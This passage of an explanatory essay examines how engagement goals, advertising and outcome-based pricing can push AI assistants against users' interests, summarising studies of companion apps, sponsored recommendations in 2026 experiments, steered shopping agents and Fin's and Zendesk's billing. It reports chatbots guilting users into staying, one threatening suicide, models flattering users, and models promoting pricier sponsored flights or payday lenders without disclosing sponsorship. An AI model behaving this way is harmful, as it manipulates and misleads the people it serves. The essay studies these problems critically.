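People stayed after the hint because they were curious. The other replies worked partly by making people angry enough to answer. Enjoyment explained none of the effect. In three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations the researchers read, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite. One person whose companion had just grabbed their arm offered to come back after 8 pm. In a further experiment, the hint worked as well after a five-minute conversation as after a fifteen-minute one, so it doesn't depend on a long attachment.

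The hint also had no measurable effect on people's wish to quit, while the plea and the grabbed arm raised it by 24 and 28 points. The researchers did not measure trust. Their closest measure was whether people found the reply manipulative, and all five replies scored higher than the neutral farewell. People apparently found the hint somewhat manipulative but didn't mind enough to leave.

Crude pressure may therefore hurt an app's reputation while subtle pressure does not. But participants rated an imaginary app after one message, and someone who got the same hint every night might well tire of it. The extra eighty seconds can earn money for an app that shows advertisements, but an app with a flat subscription profits only if the extra time makes the user more likely to renew, which these experiments could not test.

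### Relationships that are hard to end

In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) studied whole relationships instead of single goodbyes. They interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had begun a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25, and 13 of them also shared chat excerpts. Some had used companion apps, and others had become attached to general assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek.

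Chen and Hiniker use these accounts to define "relationship-based deceptive patterns", which are interface features that exploit people's urge to form and maintain relationships, and lead them to serve the product's interests instead of their own. The term also covers older tricks outside chatbots, such as an opt-out button worded to make the user feel guilty.

When one participant told his companion that he was tired of studying, it replied about whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. When another participant tried to leave a possessive character on Character.AI, the chatbot threatened suicide. The character came from a book in which he had a mental illness, so the threat may have been part of the role. It still frightened her, and she is now afraid to try another AI relationship.

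In the case with the clearest link to revenue, a woman's companion chatbot would quarrel with her and then block her. Winning it back used up her free daily messages, and she then had to pay for more, so the deployer earned money directly from a problem its own product had created. Her account doesn't show whether anyone at the company planned this.

Not every companion discouraged other relationships. When one woman said she wanted to go out and meet people, her companion encouraged her and added that it would always be there. But when she later decided to delete the app, the farewell conversation made her doubt her decision.

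The sample can't show how common any of this is, because it consists of sixteen volunteers who chose which excerpts to share, some of whom had already posted about their relationships online. Chen and Hiniker write that companions "are designed to hold onto their users", but chat excerpts are evidence of what the software did, and only weak evidence of what its designers wanted.

Many users do leave. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. By then 108 of the 439, about a quarter, had stopped using Character.AI. Those who used it most intensively at the start of the study were the most likely to have stayed.

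### General assistants as a substitute for therapy

People also turn to general assistants for emotional support. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied 18 US adults who did so at least once a week. All 18 gave interviews, and eight kept diaries for four weeks. Most had started with tasks for work or study and later moved on to personal problems.

Cost was a common reason. One participant could not afford $200 for therapy, while a chatbot subscription costs about $20 a month. For someone in that position, the alternative to the chatbot may be no help at all. A user without other help is less likely to leave a poor service, so the deployer risks less by providing one.

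Participants valued immediate, nonjudgmental help, but several also found the conversations hard to end. One had to tell an assistant to "shut up" because it kept prompting her to continue. Another said its questions made her spiral, and that a conversation with a human therapist then resolved the problem. Some diary sessions lasted four hours. A man who cut back after using a chatbot for hours at a time described something like withdrawal.

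The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether these people would have been better off without a chatbot. Interviews with users also can't establish the title's claim about what companies optimise for. Vecchione and colleagues write that some of the features that keep people from leaving may be accidental products of training. They also disclose that they began the study believing existing AI governance is inadequate.

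### Does chatbot use cause loneliness or dependence?

Surveys are hard to interpret because lonely people may use chatbots more in the first place. Zhang and colleagues found that Character.AI users who kept up heavier use reported lower well-being, mainly because they spent less time with other people in person. This could mean that chatbots displace friends, or that people use the app more after their friends move away.

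In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) asked 114 adults why they used AI, and a year later measured problematic use, which people struggle to control and which disrupts their lives. Stronger motives of every kind, including practical ones, predicted more problematic use. Using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties accounted for much more of this link than how often they used it. A company that monitors only minutes or visits could therefore miss the users most at risk.

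But Suh and colleagues measured problematic use only once, in the same survey as emotional use, so they can't tell which came first. The two measures also overlap, since one sign of problematic use is turning to the chatbot to relieve anxiety. And few participants had a serious problem, with only seven of the 114 scoring above the midpoint of the problematic-use scale.

The same people had taken part in an earlier experiment that assigned some of them to use a chatbot for social and emotional conversations every day for five weeks. A year later, Suh and colleagues found no reliable difference in problematic use between that group and the others. This is some evidence against lasting harm from a short period of emotional use, but the groups were too small to rule out a modest effect.

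*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a four-week trial that randomly assigned 981 people to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. Personal topics slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones, but tended to reduce emotional dependence. Heavier users were lonelier and more dependent, but this is only a correlation because participants chose how much to use the chatbot.

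*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a smaller trial that assigned 183 people to chat with a companion or play word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

The best causal evidence comes from *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), because it randomised use. The researchers blocked 625 regular ChatGPT users from more than thirty AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. That group also saw more people in person. The difference was still there among the 442 participants who answered a survey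 two weeks after the experiment.

The effect is small, and the participants knew which group they were in. Zhao and colleagues found no change in mood or general well-being. Only about 3% of the conversations they collected concerned relationships or personal reflection, so they studied mostly practical use. The trial therefore shows that ordinary use of an assistant can make people slightly lonelier, but it did not test companion apps.

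That loneliness can also arise without an assistant holding anyone back. Some participants without AI asked friends and colleagues the questions they would otherwise have typed into a chatbot. An assistant that quickly answers such a question meets the user's goal but also removes a reason to talk to someone.

### How approval turns into flattery

Flattery can also keep people talking, and a company can train a model to flatter without intending to. Developers often show people two answers and ask which they prefer. They use the choices to give each answer a score, commonly with the Bradley–Terry model:

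P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. Shirali points out that this method assumes people's choices match their true interests.

Suppose a user complains about a colleague. Sixty per cent of raters prefer an answer that takes the user's side, and 40% prefer one that encourages the user to consider how the colleague might see it. The formula gives the flattering answer a score about 0.4 higher. A model trained only to maximise the score would take the user's side every time, not 60% of the time. Developers usually limit how far this training can change a model, but a slight preference among raters can still become a strong one in the model. This can happen whether the developer is a company or a charity.

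The revenue motive matters more when a company decides whether to correct the flattery. If a franker version gets lower ratings or fewer return visits, managers see the loss within weeks. The benefit, perhaps that the user handled a quarrel better, never appears in the company's figures, so even managers who dislike flattery could keep putting off the correction.

This account partly fits the ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 for being too agreeable. According to Vecchione and colleagues, OpenAI admitted in its own review that it had not considered the problem a serious enough safety concern to block the launch. This is evidence that OpenAI gave the problem low priority, but not that it decided to protect revenue. OpenAI withdrew the update after users complained, so in this case user pressure favoured the correction.

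Users don't always want such corrections. Although several of Vecchione and colleagues' participants had told their chatbots not to flatter them, a man who had built a romantic partner in ChatGPT said OpenAI had "lobotomized" her when it withdrew the model he was using. A company that keeps a model people have grown attached to may be protecting its revenue, sparing its users distress, or both.

### Companies' promises about time spent

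OpenAI has said that less time in ChatGPT can be a sign that it worked, and Anthropic has said that the most useful conversation may be a short one. Participants in Vecchione and colleagues' study complain that assistants end every exchange with another question, which seems inconsistent with those statements. But a follow-up question can be useful, and on a flat subscription each extra message costs the deployer money. The habit could easily come from raters who liked answers that offered more help.

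De Freitas and colleagues left general assistants out of the goodbye study, so it doesn't test either company's promise. Running the same test on ChatGPT and Claude would show how they respond when someone wants to leave, but not whether the companies reward longer use.

OpenAI could use better measures than time or return visits. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) shows that OpenAI and MIT planned the 981-person trial together and used standard questionnaires to measure loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use. If OpenAI gave the same questionnaires to people testing a new version of ChatGPT, it could see whether dependence rose along with return visits.

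## Does advertising turn an assistant away from the user's goal?

A companion app profits when someone keeps talking. A deployer that sells advertising can also profit from what the user chooses, because the option that suits the user best may earn the deployer nothing while another option earns it money.

### Why an intermediary sends people past the best option

Economists call it search diversion when an intermediary makes people search more than they would like. *Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?* (Hagiu and Jullien, 2007) gives the example of supermarkets, which put bread and milk at the back so that shoppers walk past other products.

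In their model, an intermediary guides people to two stores. Each user prefers one of them, but only the intermediary knows which store is which. It sends a share q of users to their favourite store first and the rest to the other one. The favourite is worth H to the user, the other store is worth L, and each visit costs the user c in time and effort. Some people's time costs so little that they visit both stores anyway. The others stop once they have found their favourite, so they make 2 − q visits on average. They use the service only if the average visit is worth its cost:

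c ≤ (H + (1 − q)·L) / (2 − q)

Suppose there are 1,000 potential users whose costs per visit are spread evenly between $0 and $10, and that H is $8 and L is $2. These numbers are invented.

| Share sent to their favourite store first | 100% | 75% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who use the service | 800 | 680 | 600 |
| Visits to favourite stores | 800 | 680 | 600 |
| Visits to less suitable stores | 200 | 320 | 400 |
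| Revenue at $1 per favourite visit, $3 per other visit | $1,400 | $1,640 | $1,800 |
| Revenue at $1 per favourite visit, $0.50 per other visit | $900 | $840 | $800 |

When the less suitable store pays more, the intermediary earns the most by making recommendations no better than a coin toss. It can't make them any less accurate, because users would then do the opposite of what it recommended. Everyone who uses the service still reaches their favourite store, but many get there late.

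Diversion drives some users away from the intermediary, and it drives away more when many are already close to giving up. It is also less profitable when the user's favourite store brings in good revenue. In a later paper, *Strategic Search Diversion, Product Affiliation, and Platform Competition*, Hagiu and Jullien find that platforms that charge users an access fee have weaker incentives to divert them. Diversion may also offset some of its harm to users, because it changes the mix of customers each store gets and can push stores to lower their prices.

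Hagiu and Jullien compare a magazine's articles to the store a shopper prefers and its advertisements to the other store. By that comparison, an assistant with free users is a bad case, because the deployer earns money from them only through advertisements. But the model also implies that the deployer gains from making a credible public promise of restraint, because users who can't observe how good the recommendations are will otherwise expect the worst.

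### What models do when told about a sponsor

A language model can divert a user within the answer itself. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models whose instructions mentioned sponsors. They based their categories on advertising regulation and on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, which ask speakers to be truthful, relevant and clear and to say no more than they need to. The tests cover seven kinds of conduct:

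- recommending a more expensive sponsored product
- bringing up a sponsored option that the user didn't ask for
- describing it too favourably
- leaving out its price
- leaving out the sponsorship
- promoting a service the user doesn't need
- promoting a service likely to harm the user

In the main test, the model was the booking assistant on a travel site with airline sponsors. A user wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai, and the model could offer two similar economy flights. The sponsored flight cost about twice as much as the other. The user's job and circumstances suggested either wealth or hardship.

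Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the sponsored flight 83% of the time. Most models recommended it less often to users who seemed poorer, but eight of the 23 still did so more than half the time. Only Gemini 3 Pro (0%) and Claude 4.5 Opus (27%) recommended it to those users less than 30% of the time.

Reasoning before answering didn't reliably protect users. It raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for users who seemed well off and lowered it by 9 points for users who seemed poor, though the decrease was within the margin of error.

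Wu and colleagues then varied the user's wealth and the site's commission, and fitted this equation to each model's choices:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β·(c_n − c_s)/w + γ·r·c_s

c_s and c_n are the prices of the sponsored and unsponsored flights, w is the user's wealth and r is the commission rate. β measures how strongly the model responds to the user's extra cost, γ measures how strongly it responds to the site's commission, and α measures its tendency to recommend the sponsor regardless of either. Most models responded to the user's cost, while the commission had a less consistent effect. This looks more like following a hint about sponsors than trying to maximise the site's income. However, some models already recommended the sponsor so often that a higher commission could hardly make them recommend it more.

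Explicit instructions affected the models' recommendations, but not reliably. When Wu and colleagues told the models to serve only the customer, only the company or both equally, most shifted as instructed, but only partly. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsored flight more often under almost every instruction, often more than 90% of the time even when told to serve only the customer. Claude 4.5 Opus, without extended reasoning, recommended it less often under all three instructions.

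In another test, the user asked to book a particular airline that was not a sponsor, and the researchers checked whether the model brought up a sponsored alternative. Grok 4.1 Fast did so every time, and GPT-5.1 with reasoning did so about 94% of the time. The paper gives conflicting figures for Claude 4.5 Opus, 28% to 50% in the text but 56% to 90% in a table.

The models stated nothing false about the flights. When they mentioned the alternative, they left out its price 21% of the time on average, and Qwen 3 Next did so 24% of the time. They failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65% of cases on average. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never described the sponsored flight as the better one, but it also almost never mentioned the sponsorship, which users need to know about.

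The test closest to the case of a deployer profiting from an unmet goal used mathematics problems. The instructions encouraged the model to promote study services such as Chegg when the user would benefit. A deployer that earns referral fees could gain if the model withheld the solution, but every model tried to solve the problem every time. Some also recommended a sponsor, including Grok 4.1 Fast in 47% of answers and Claude 4.5 Opus in 25%, while GPT-5.1 never did.

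When the user was in financial trouble and the sponsors were payday lenders, Claude 4.5 Opus promoted them in at most 1% of answers. Every other model in that test did so more than 60% of the time.

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments on twelve models. The ten open models recommended the more expensive flight in 46.9% of trials, but only 1.0% when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. Asking for a table is an easy defence for someone comparing prices, but Maier and colleagues don't expect comparison shopping to solve the problem of payday loans. They also found that these measurements are fragile. In their first attempt, the program that classified the answers had too little space to output its classifications, and the measured sponsored rate was 4.7%, whereas the original results implied about 65%.

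Researchers invented the instructions used in all of these experiments. The results show that a deployer could get many models to favour a sponsor with a few sentences, but not that any deployer has written such instructions. The models had no revenue to protect, so the results are evidence of how models behave under instruction, not of any company's intent. The newest models in Wu and colleagues' tests date from late 2025, and Maier and colleagues added open models released as late as April 2026. Later models may behave differently. Wu and colleagues also put the sponsorship in the instructions of the model that wrote the answer, which is not how OpenAI says advertising in ChatGPT works.

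### How advertising works in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, they may appear for adults on the Free plan and on Go, a cheaper subscription, but not on Plus, Pro or the business and education plans. More than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns by 21 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* puts the number at 20,000 in late August.

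OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put advertising revenue at $1 billion a year at the end of August. That is less than a dollar a year for each of ChatGPT's more than one billion weekly users, compared with $240 from someone who pays $20 a month. Many of those users see no advertisements, so the figure for those who do is higher, but OpenAI still has plenty of reason to try to raise it.

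A labelled advertisement appears below the answer. OpenAI's system chooses it based on the topic and apparent purpose of the conversation and the advertiser's text and targeting choices. If the user allows personalisation, the system also uses past chats and memory. OpenAI excludes conversations about sensitive subjects such as health and politics.

If several advertisements qualify, the system considers their relevance and bids. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes this as a relevance-weighted second-price auction, in which advertisers can pay for views or for clicks. In the usual form of such an auction, a bid of $2 with a relevance score of 0.9 counts as $1.80 and beats a bid of $3 with a score of 0.5, which counts as $1.50. The winner pays just enough to stay ahead, about $1.67. An advertiser therefore can't simply outbid everyone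 with an irrelevant product, but a relevant advertisement may not be for the product that suits the user best.

OpenAI says that advertisers can't influence answers, that ads run on separate systems from the chat model, and that ChatGPT has no access to an ad unless the user shares it. But Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that a custom language model interprets what the user wants over several turns of conversation and runs the auction that selects the ads.

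Outsiders can check part of OpenAI's description by examining the data that ChatGPT sends to a user's browser. AI Beat (2026) summarises an analysis of this data, which found that each advertisement arrives as a separate object in the same stream as the answer's text. This is consistent with OpenAI's description, because an advertisement can share a stream with the answer without the chat model having used it to write the answer. But outsiders can't tell from browser data how OpenAI trains the model, or whether advertising revenue affects which version it releases.

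Advertising can also enter an answer when the deployer sells no ads. *Ads for Agents* (2026) measures ads that outside tools place in the results they return to a model. The model reads these results before it answers.

Keeping advertisements out of the answer stops an advertiser from buying a recommendation, but it doesn't remove the deployer's incentive to give worse answers. Bing's advertisements were separate from its search results, but its revenue rose when a bug made the results worse. A vague answer in ChatGPT could likewise make the advertisement below it more tempting, and a follow-up question gives OpenAI another chance to show one.

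There is no evidence that OpenAI has acted on this incentive, and the company says it doesn't optimise for time spent. In a March update to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI reported that the ads had no effect on its measures of consumer trust. It gave no figures, and people can trust an assistant even if it takes longer than necessary to help them.

OpenAI's Free plan would allow a better test, because users can turn off advertisements in return for fewer messages and less access to some tools. A researcher could ask the same questions from accounts with and without advertisements and count the messages needed to get a correct answer. A difference would suggest that OpenAI treats users who see advertisements differently. But the comparison would not show whether advertising had made the model worse for everyone.

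The separation may also change. OpenAI says it will explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT, but doesn't specify them.

### The case for advertising

OpenAI mainly argues that advertising helps pay for free access. For someone who can't afford a subscription, a good answer with an advertisement below it is much better than no answer. The advertisement may even help if the user is looking for something to buy.

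Advertising also gives the deployer a reason to serve free users generously, because each message can bring in revenue. Without advertising, free users' messages only add to the deployer's computing costs, so the deployer gains by rationing them. OpenAI, for example, gives Free users fewer messages a day if they turn off advertisements.

Wu and colleagues reply that anyone making an argument about access should count what users lose when an assistant favours sponsors. That loss could be large if the assistant steers them to a flight at twice the price. It is much less clear that they lose anything comparable when a separate advertisement appears below the answer.

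Defenders of advertising can also argue that a useless assistant would lose its users. Hagiu and Jullien's model includes this risk, but the risk doesn't always prevent diversion. In the example above, when the less suitable store pays three times as much, revenue rises by 29% even though a quarter of users leave. OpenAI has more to lose than that intermediary, because a free user who leaves will never buy a subscription.

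The risk of losing users also restrains a deployer only if those users notice the problem. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that instructing models to include advertisements lowered their scores on some benchmarks by only about 2%. An assistant could therefore give biased shopping advice and remain good at almost everything else. Someone who paid too much for a flight might never find out, and might keep using the assistant because it helps them with spreadsheets.

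Banning advertisements would not guarantee honest recommendations. *Inflated Recommendations* (Peitz and Sobolev, 2025) shows that a company selling its own product can also profit from recommending it in ways that reduce welfare.

### Agents in marketplaces that steer them

An assistant whose deployer sells no advertising can still fail the user when it shops on a website that does. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AI agents that shop on a user's behalf, using nine simulated marketplaces for things like groceries, lodging and general shopping. In each of 52 tasks, the user described what they wanted and exactly one product was best.

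The agents did every task in two versions of the marketplace. One version used eight common sales techniques, including sponsored placement, biased ranking, scarcity warnings and drip pricing, which reveals part of the price only later in the purchase. The matched control used none of them but had identical products, final prices and other facts. None of the techniques involved a false statement about a product.

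Across five families of models, agents bought the best product in 78.6% of the control runs but only 17.3% of the runs with steering. Steering thus lowered the rate by 61.3 percentage points in agents that could otherwise do the task. The most robust model, GPT-5.6-Sol at low reasoning effort, fell from 91.0% to 53.8%.

Of the eight techniques, sponsored placement lowered success the most on its own. In the general shopping marketplace, it cut GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate from 100% to 63.3%, while all eight together cut it to 51.7%. In another experiment, Li and colleagues moved one inferior product into a sponsored position near the top of the results. Before the move, agents looked at the product in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. Afterward, they looked at it in all 60 and bought it in 48, so the placement did more than bring the product to their attention.

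More reasoning helped in small marketplaces, where high effort raised GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate under steering from 51.7% to 90%. It didn't help in a harder test with 2,112 products on 88 pages of results, where the same model at high effort found the best product in 90% of control runs but in none of the 50 runs with steering. Each time it was steered, it stopped on the first page and bought something that met the basic requirements.

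Agents also assumed priorities the user hadn't stated. When the user asked for a light laptop with a long battery life, agents usually favoured whichever feature the request mentioned first. An agent that misreads the user's goal in this way is easier for a marketplace to steer.

These tests show how badly steering can affect agents, but not how often it does so on real websites. The marketplaces used all eight techniques at once and never promoted the best product, whereas a real shop sometimes does. The main score also counted buying anything but the best product as a failure, even if the agent chose one that was nearly as good.

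Li and colleagues reduced the problem with software that made the agent write down the user's requirements before browsing. The software also gave the agent a tool for checking, before a purchase, whether it had searched enough and settled the important facts. In the test with 2,112 products, this raised GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate under steering from 0% to 80%. Giving similar advice in the instructions alone raised it to only 13.3%.

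Agents that did the extra checking with the new software took 2.6 times as long to run in the general shopping marketplace. Under a flat subscription, the deployer pays for that extra work, so the deployer saves money when the agent stops at the first page of results.

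## Does paying for results remove the incentive?

A deployer profits from stopping too soon under flat fees and from going on too long under token billing. If it earned money only when the user got the result, it would lose by doing either. In the job-search illustration, a fee due only on success made the good service worth more to its deployer than the poor one. But the companies that sell results often decide for themselves whether a result has occurred.

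Charging for results is becoming more common. *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) cites a survey in which 23% of companies building AI products charged this way, up from 18% six months earlier. The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reports that OpenAI now lets some large customers pay only when its AI completes a task, such as handling a support request. Companies that sell AI for customer service publish their billing rules in detail, so they are the easiest to examine.

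### What Fin counts as a result

Fin is an AI agent that answers customers' questions for other businesses. Intercom, which developed it, later renamed itself Fin, and Salesforce completed its $3.6 billion purchase of the company in September 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Salesforce closes Fin and weighs a $2bn Listen Labs deal*).

Two companies share the deployer's role. A firm, such as an online shop, puts Fin on its website, and the vendor, Intercom, charges the firm each time Fin produces a result. The customer who wants help pays neither company for the conversation.

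The vendor charges $0.99 per resolution, at most once per conversation. *Fin AI Agent outcomes* (Sher) describes two kinds of resolution. A resolution is confirmed when the customer says the answer helped, and assumed when the customer leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for more help. When Fin runs on another company's helpdesk software, 24 hours of silence from the customer counts as an assumed resolution (Fin).

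The firm pays nothing when Fin detects frustration and passes the customer to a person. If a customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, the vendor cancels the charge, even in a later billing period. But the firm pays 99 cents if a frustrated customer leaves after an answer.

According to Sher's page, the firm isn't charged if a customer asks for a human "at any point", but there is an odd exception. If the firm has set Fin to collect information before a handoff, and the customer asks for a person but then stops replying, the firm still pays for a resolution.

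The vendor earns nothing if a customer doesn't reply to a clarifying question, because Fin hasn't given an answer. This rule is fair to the firm, but it means the vendor can earn more when Fin guesses than when it asks. If a customer writes "my order is wrong" and is likely to leave soon, the vendor earns 99 cents if Fin answers with the returns policy and nothing if Fin asks what is wrong with the order. Token billing has the opposite fault, because the vendor gets paid for every unnecessary question.

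In March 2026, Intercom began charging for "outcomes" instead of resolutions. A firm can write a Procedure, a set of steps for Fin to follow, that ends by handing the customer to a member of staff. The firm now pays $0.99 when Fin completes those steps, but nothing if a general rule sends the same customer to the same team (Intercom).

Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) gives a reasonable explanation for this. Some firms want a person to approve a disputed payment, and Fin saves that person time by gathering the facts first. But a customer waiting for approval does not have the money yet. The fee now depends on whether Fin did what the firm told it to, which may differ from what the customer wanted.

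Fin also screens sales prospects. The vendor charges $9.99 for each prospect Fin marks as meeting the firm's criteria and $0.99 for each it marks as not meeting them, so the vendor earns $9 more when Fin passes a doubtful case. The firm writes the criteria and can read the conversations, which limits the risk, but it pays the higher fee even if the prospect never buys anything.

### What the vendor gains when a customer gives up

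As a made-up example, suppose Fin handles 1,000 conversations for a firm. It solves the problem in 500. In another 150, the customer gives up and leaves silently, and the remaining 350 customers go to a human.

If the vendor bills all 650 conversations that ended without a human, the firm pays $643.50. Of that, $148.50 pays for failures, and each real solution costs the firm $1.29 instead of 99 cents.

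The overpayment matters less than its effect on the vendor's incentive. The next table shows how the vendor's revenue changes when one conversation ends differently.

| Change to one conversation | If silence counts as success | If only real solutions count |
|---|---|---|
| Fin solves a problem that would have gone to a human | +$0.99 | +$0.99 |
| A customer who would have gone to a human gives up | +$0.99 | $0 |
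| Fin solves a problem for a customer who would have given up | $0 | +$0.99 |
| A customer who would have given up goes to a human | −$0.99 | $0 |

When a customer's silence counts as a result, paying for results replaces the incentive to delay with an incentive to end the conversation. The vendor earns as much from discouraging a customer as from helping one. It earns no more by helping the 150 who give up, and it loses money if Fin offers them a human sooner.

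Customers who come back reduce this gain. If 60 of the 150 return to the same conversation, the vendor cancels $59.40 of charges. Sher's page doesn't describe any cancelled charge for a customer who telephones instead or buys from someone else next time. A firm that hears enough complaints can also drop Fin.

Nobody outside these companies knows how many silent customers had failed to get help. Fin's published success rates don't reveal it, because they include assumed resolutions. Intercom reported an average of 67% in March 2026, and Salesforce (2026) cited 76% in June. A firm can look up every conversation it paid for, so it could learn more by asking a sample of the silent customers whether the answer worked.

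### The complaint about stepping in, and Intercom's defence

In *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design* (bosbeest, 2025), a customer of Intercom describes a firm that supplies photo equipment to theme parks and other venues. When the equipment fails, visitors queue and the venue loses money. Fin resolved about 12% of the firm's conversations and often gave wrong instructions. Staff who noticed would interrupt to help, but the firm found that Intercom was charging it for those conversations as if Fin had resolved them.

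Staff could avoid the charge only by letting a stressed customer try the wrong steps, fail and ask for a human. During a server outage, the firm wanted to tell everyone at once that it was working on the problem, and each of those replies cost about a dollar. According to bosbeest, Intercom explained that without the rule, a firm could avoid ever paying by interrupting every correct answer just before the customer confirmed it.

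That concern is legitimate, because outcome-based pricing gives the payer a reason to deny success and the seller a reason to claim it. As a compromise, another participant in the thread suggested that Intercom allow free interruptions and investigate only firms that interrupted unusually often. An Intercom support engineer eventually agreed that stepping in showed good judgement and passed the complaint on. Sher's current rules still charge the firm when a colleague takes over after an answer, unless the customer has asked for more help.

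The thread shows that the rule can slow service, but not how often it does. Other participants had better experiences. One reported that the share of confirmed resolutions rose from 15% to almost 30% after Fin began learning from past conversations.

Intercom's main argument for its pricing is that the vendor pays for its own failures. Des Traynor, a co-founder, says in Tech Disruptors' *Intercom Co-Founder on Outcome-Based AI Pricing Model* (2026) that the company didn't charge when it didn't do the work properly. At first Intercom expected to spend $1.21 delivering each resolution it sold for 99 cents, a loss of 22 cents. Rike and Buchanan report that margins later recovered. A vendor charging by the token would have passed those costs on to the firm deploying the assistant. Intercom also offered a guarantee of up to $1 million if Fin missed its resolution targets (GTMnow, 2026).

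Intercom says the average resolution rate has risen every month. The pricing may have contributed by pushing the company to improve Fin, but the underlying models also improved over the same period, regardless of how vendors charged. A stronger incentive also makes the definition of success more important, because a vendor with a large guarantee at stake gains even more from counting silent customers as satisfied.

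### Can an AI judge tell success from silence?

Zendesk, a rival of Fin, adds a language model check. Under the rules it used before May 2026, a conversation in its basic messaging product became billable after 72 hours of inactivity if the AI judged the answer relevant. For its more advanced agents, the model judged from the conversation whether the customer had received a satisfactory solution (Zendesk).

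The rules for counting a resolution varied by product. By default, the judge assessed advanced messaging conversations two hours after the first message, too soon for a customer who planned to try the advice that evening. In an older product, a click on a suggested help article could count as a resolution, even if the customer then closed the page. One Zendesk customer complained on a help page that the company had counted an automatic out-of-hours flow as a resolution.

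Zendesk introduced new categories of resolution on 18 May 2026. *Zendesk AI Review 2026* (Díaz, 2026) quotes the company as billing only "verified" resolutions, those that extra signals confirm were complete and satisfactory. "Contained" resolutions, which the AI handled without a human but which lack that confirmation, are free. Zendesk's help page is less clear, since it describes several tiers of resolution that cost different amounts (Zendesk). Díaz's employer, Aissist, sells a competing product but calls the new rule an improvement.

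Suppose such a judge accepts 95% of the 500 real solutions in the example and wrongly accepts 20% of the 150 silent failures. At the same price, the vendor bills for 505 conversations and collects $499.95, of which $29.70 is for failures. More importantly, helping a customer who would have given up now earns the vendor an extra 74 cents on average instead of nothing, so even this imperfect judge restores most of the 99-cent incentive.

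But Zendesk both runs the judge and collects the money. Díaz found no outside audit, no published error rate and no procedure for disputing a decision. In November 2026, Zendesk announced plans in which a firm sets an "Outcome Budget" and Zendesk evaluates each outcome and shows what counts towards the budget (Zendesk). Firms can use that information to find mistakes, though they would need to know what happened to the customer afterwards. Intercom's head of pricing also expects AI to verify resolutions in future (Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*).

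A judge that reads only the transcript can't detect a convincing answer that turns out to be false. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. He bought tickets and flew, but the airline refused his claim because its policy didn't allow claims after travel. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees. The conversation would have looked like a success to both the customer and a judge for days. Air Canada was slow to correct the error, but nothing suggests that anyone designed the chatbot to mislead.

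### When the firm gains from a failure

The photo-equipment firm objected to paying for bad answers because it wanted what its customers wanted. A firm may not object to paying for bad answers when its customers are seeking refunds or cancellations.

Suppose a customer asks for an $80 refund, receives a confusing answer and gives up. The vendor earns 99 cents and the firm keeps the other $79.01. If a customer fails to cancel a $15-a-month subscription and keeps it for three more months, the firm collects $45. Both companies gain from the failure, and the customer, who loses, has no say in how they define a result.

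A more accurate judge doesn't solve this. If it doesn't count the failed refund request as an outcome, the firm saves 99 cents and still keeps the $80. Fin also charges for handoffs, so a firm could even be billed for obstructing its customers. If it wrote a Procedure that sent everyone who wanted to cancel to a team that tried to dissuade them, Fin would complete a billable outcome by following it.

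Reputation limits how far a firm will go, since angry customers may not buy again. The limit is weakest for customers who are already leaving, because the firm has little future business to lose from them.

Firms have put obstacles in customers' way without using AI. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) case over its Prime subscription, with $1 billion as a civil penalty and $1.5 billion for customer refunds. The FTC alleged that Amazon had enrolled people without proper consent and knowingly made it difficult to cancel. Staff named the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long epic, and according to the complaint it took four pages, six clicks and a choice among 15 options.

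Amazon settled without admitting wrongdoing. The case concerned the design of web pages and did not involve AI. It supports the claim that firms can profit from making customers give up, but does not show whether they have used AI agents to do it.

An AI agent could make such obstacles harder to see from outside, because each customer gets a different conversation and there is no fixed page to screenshot. But firms write instructions for their agents. If a firm wrote a Procedure telling Fin to withhold the cancellation link until a customer had asked three times, that would be direct evidence of intent, which investigators rarely get from a badly designed page.

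### Paying for the part that someone can measure

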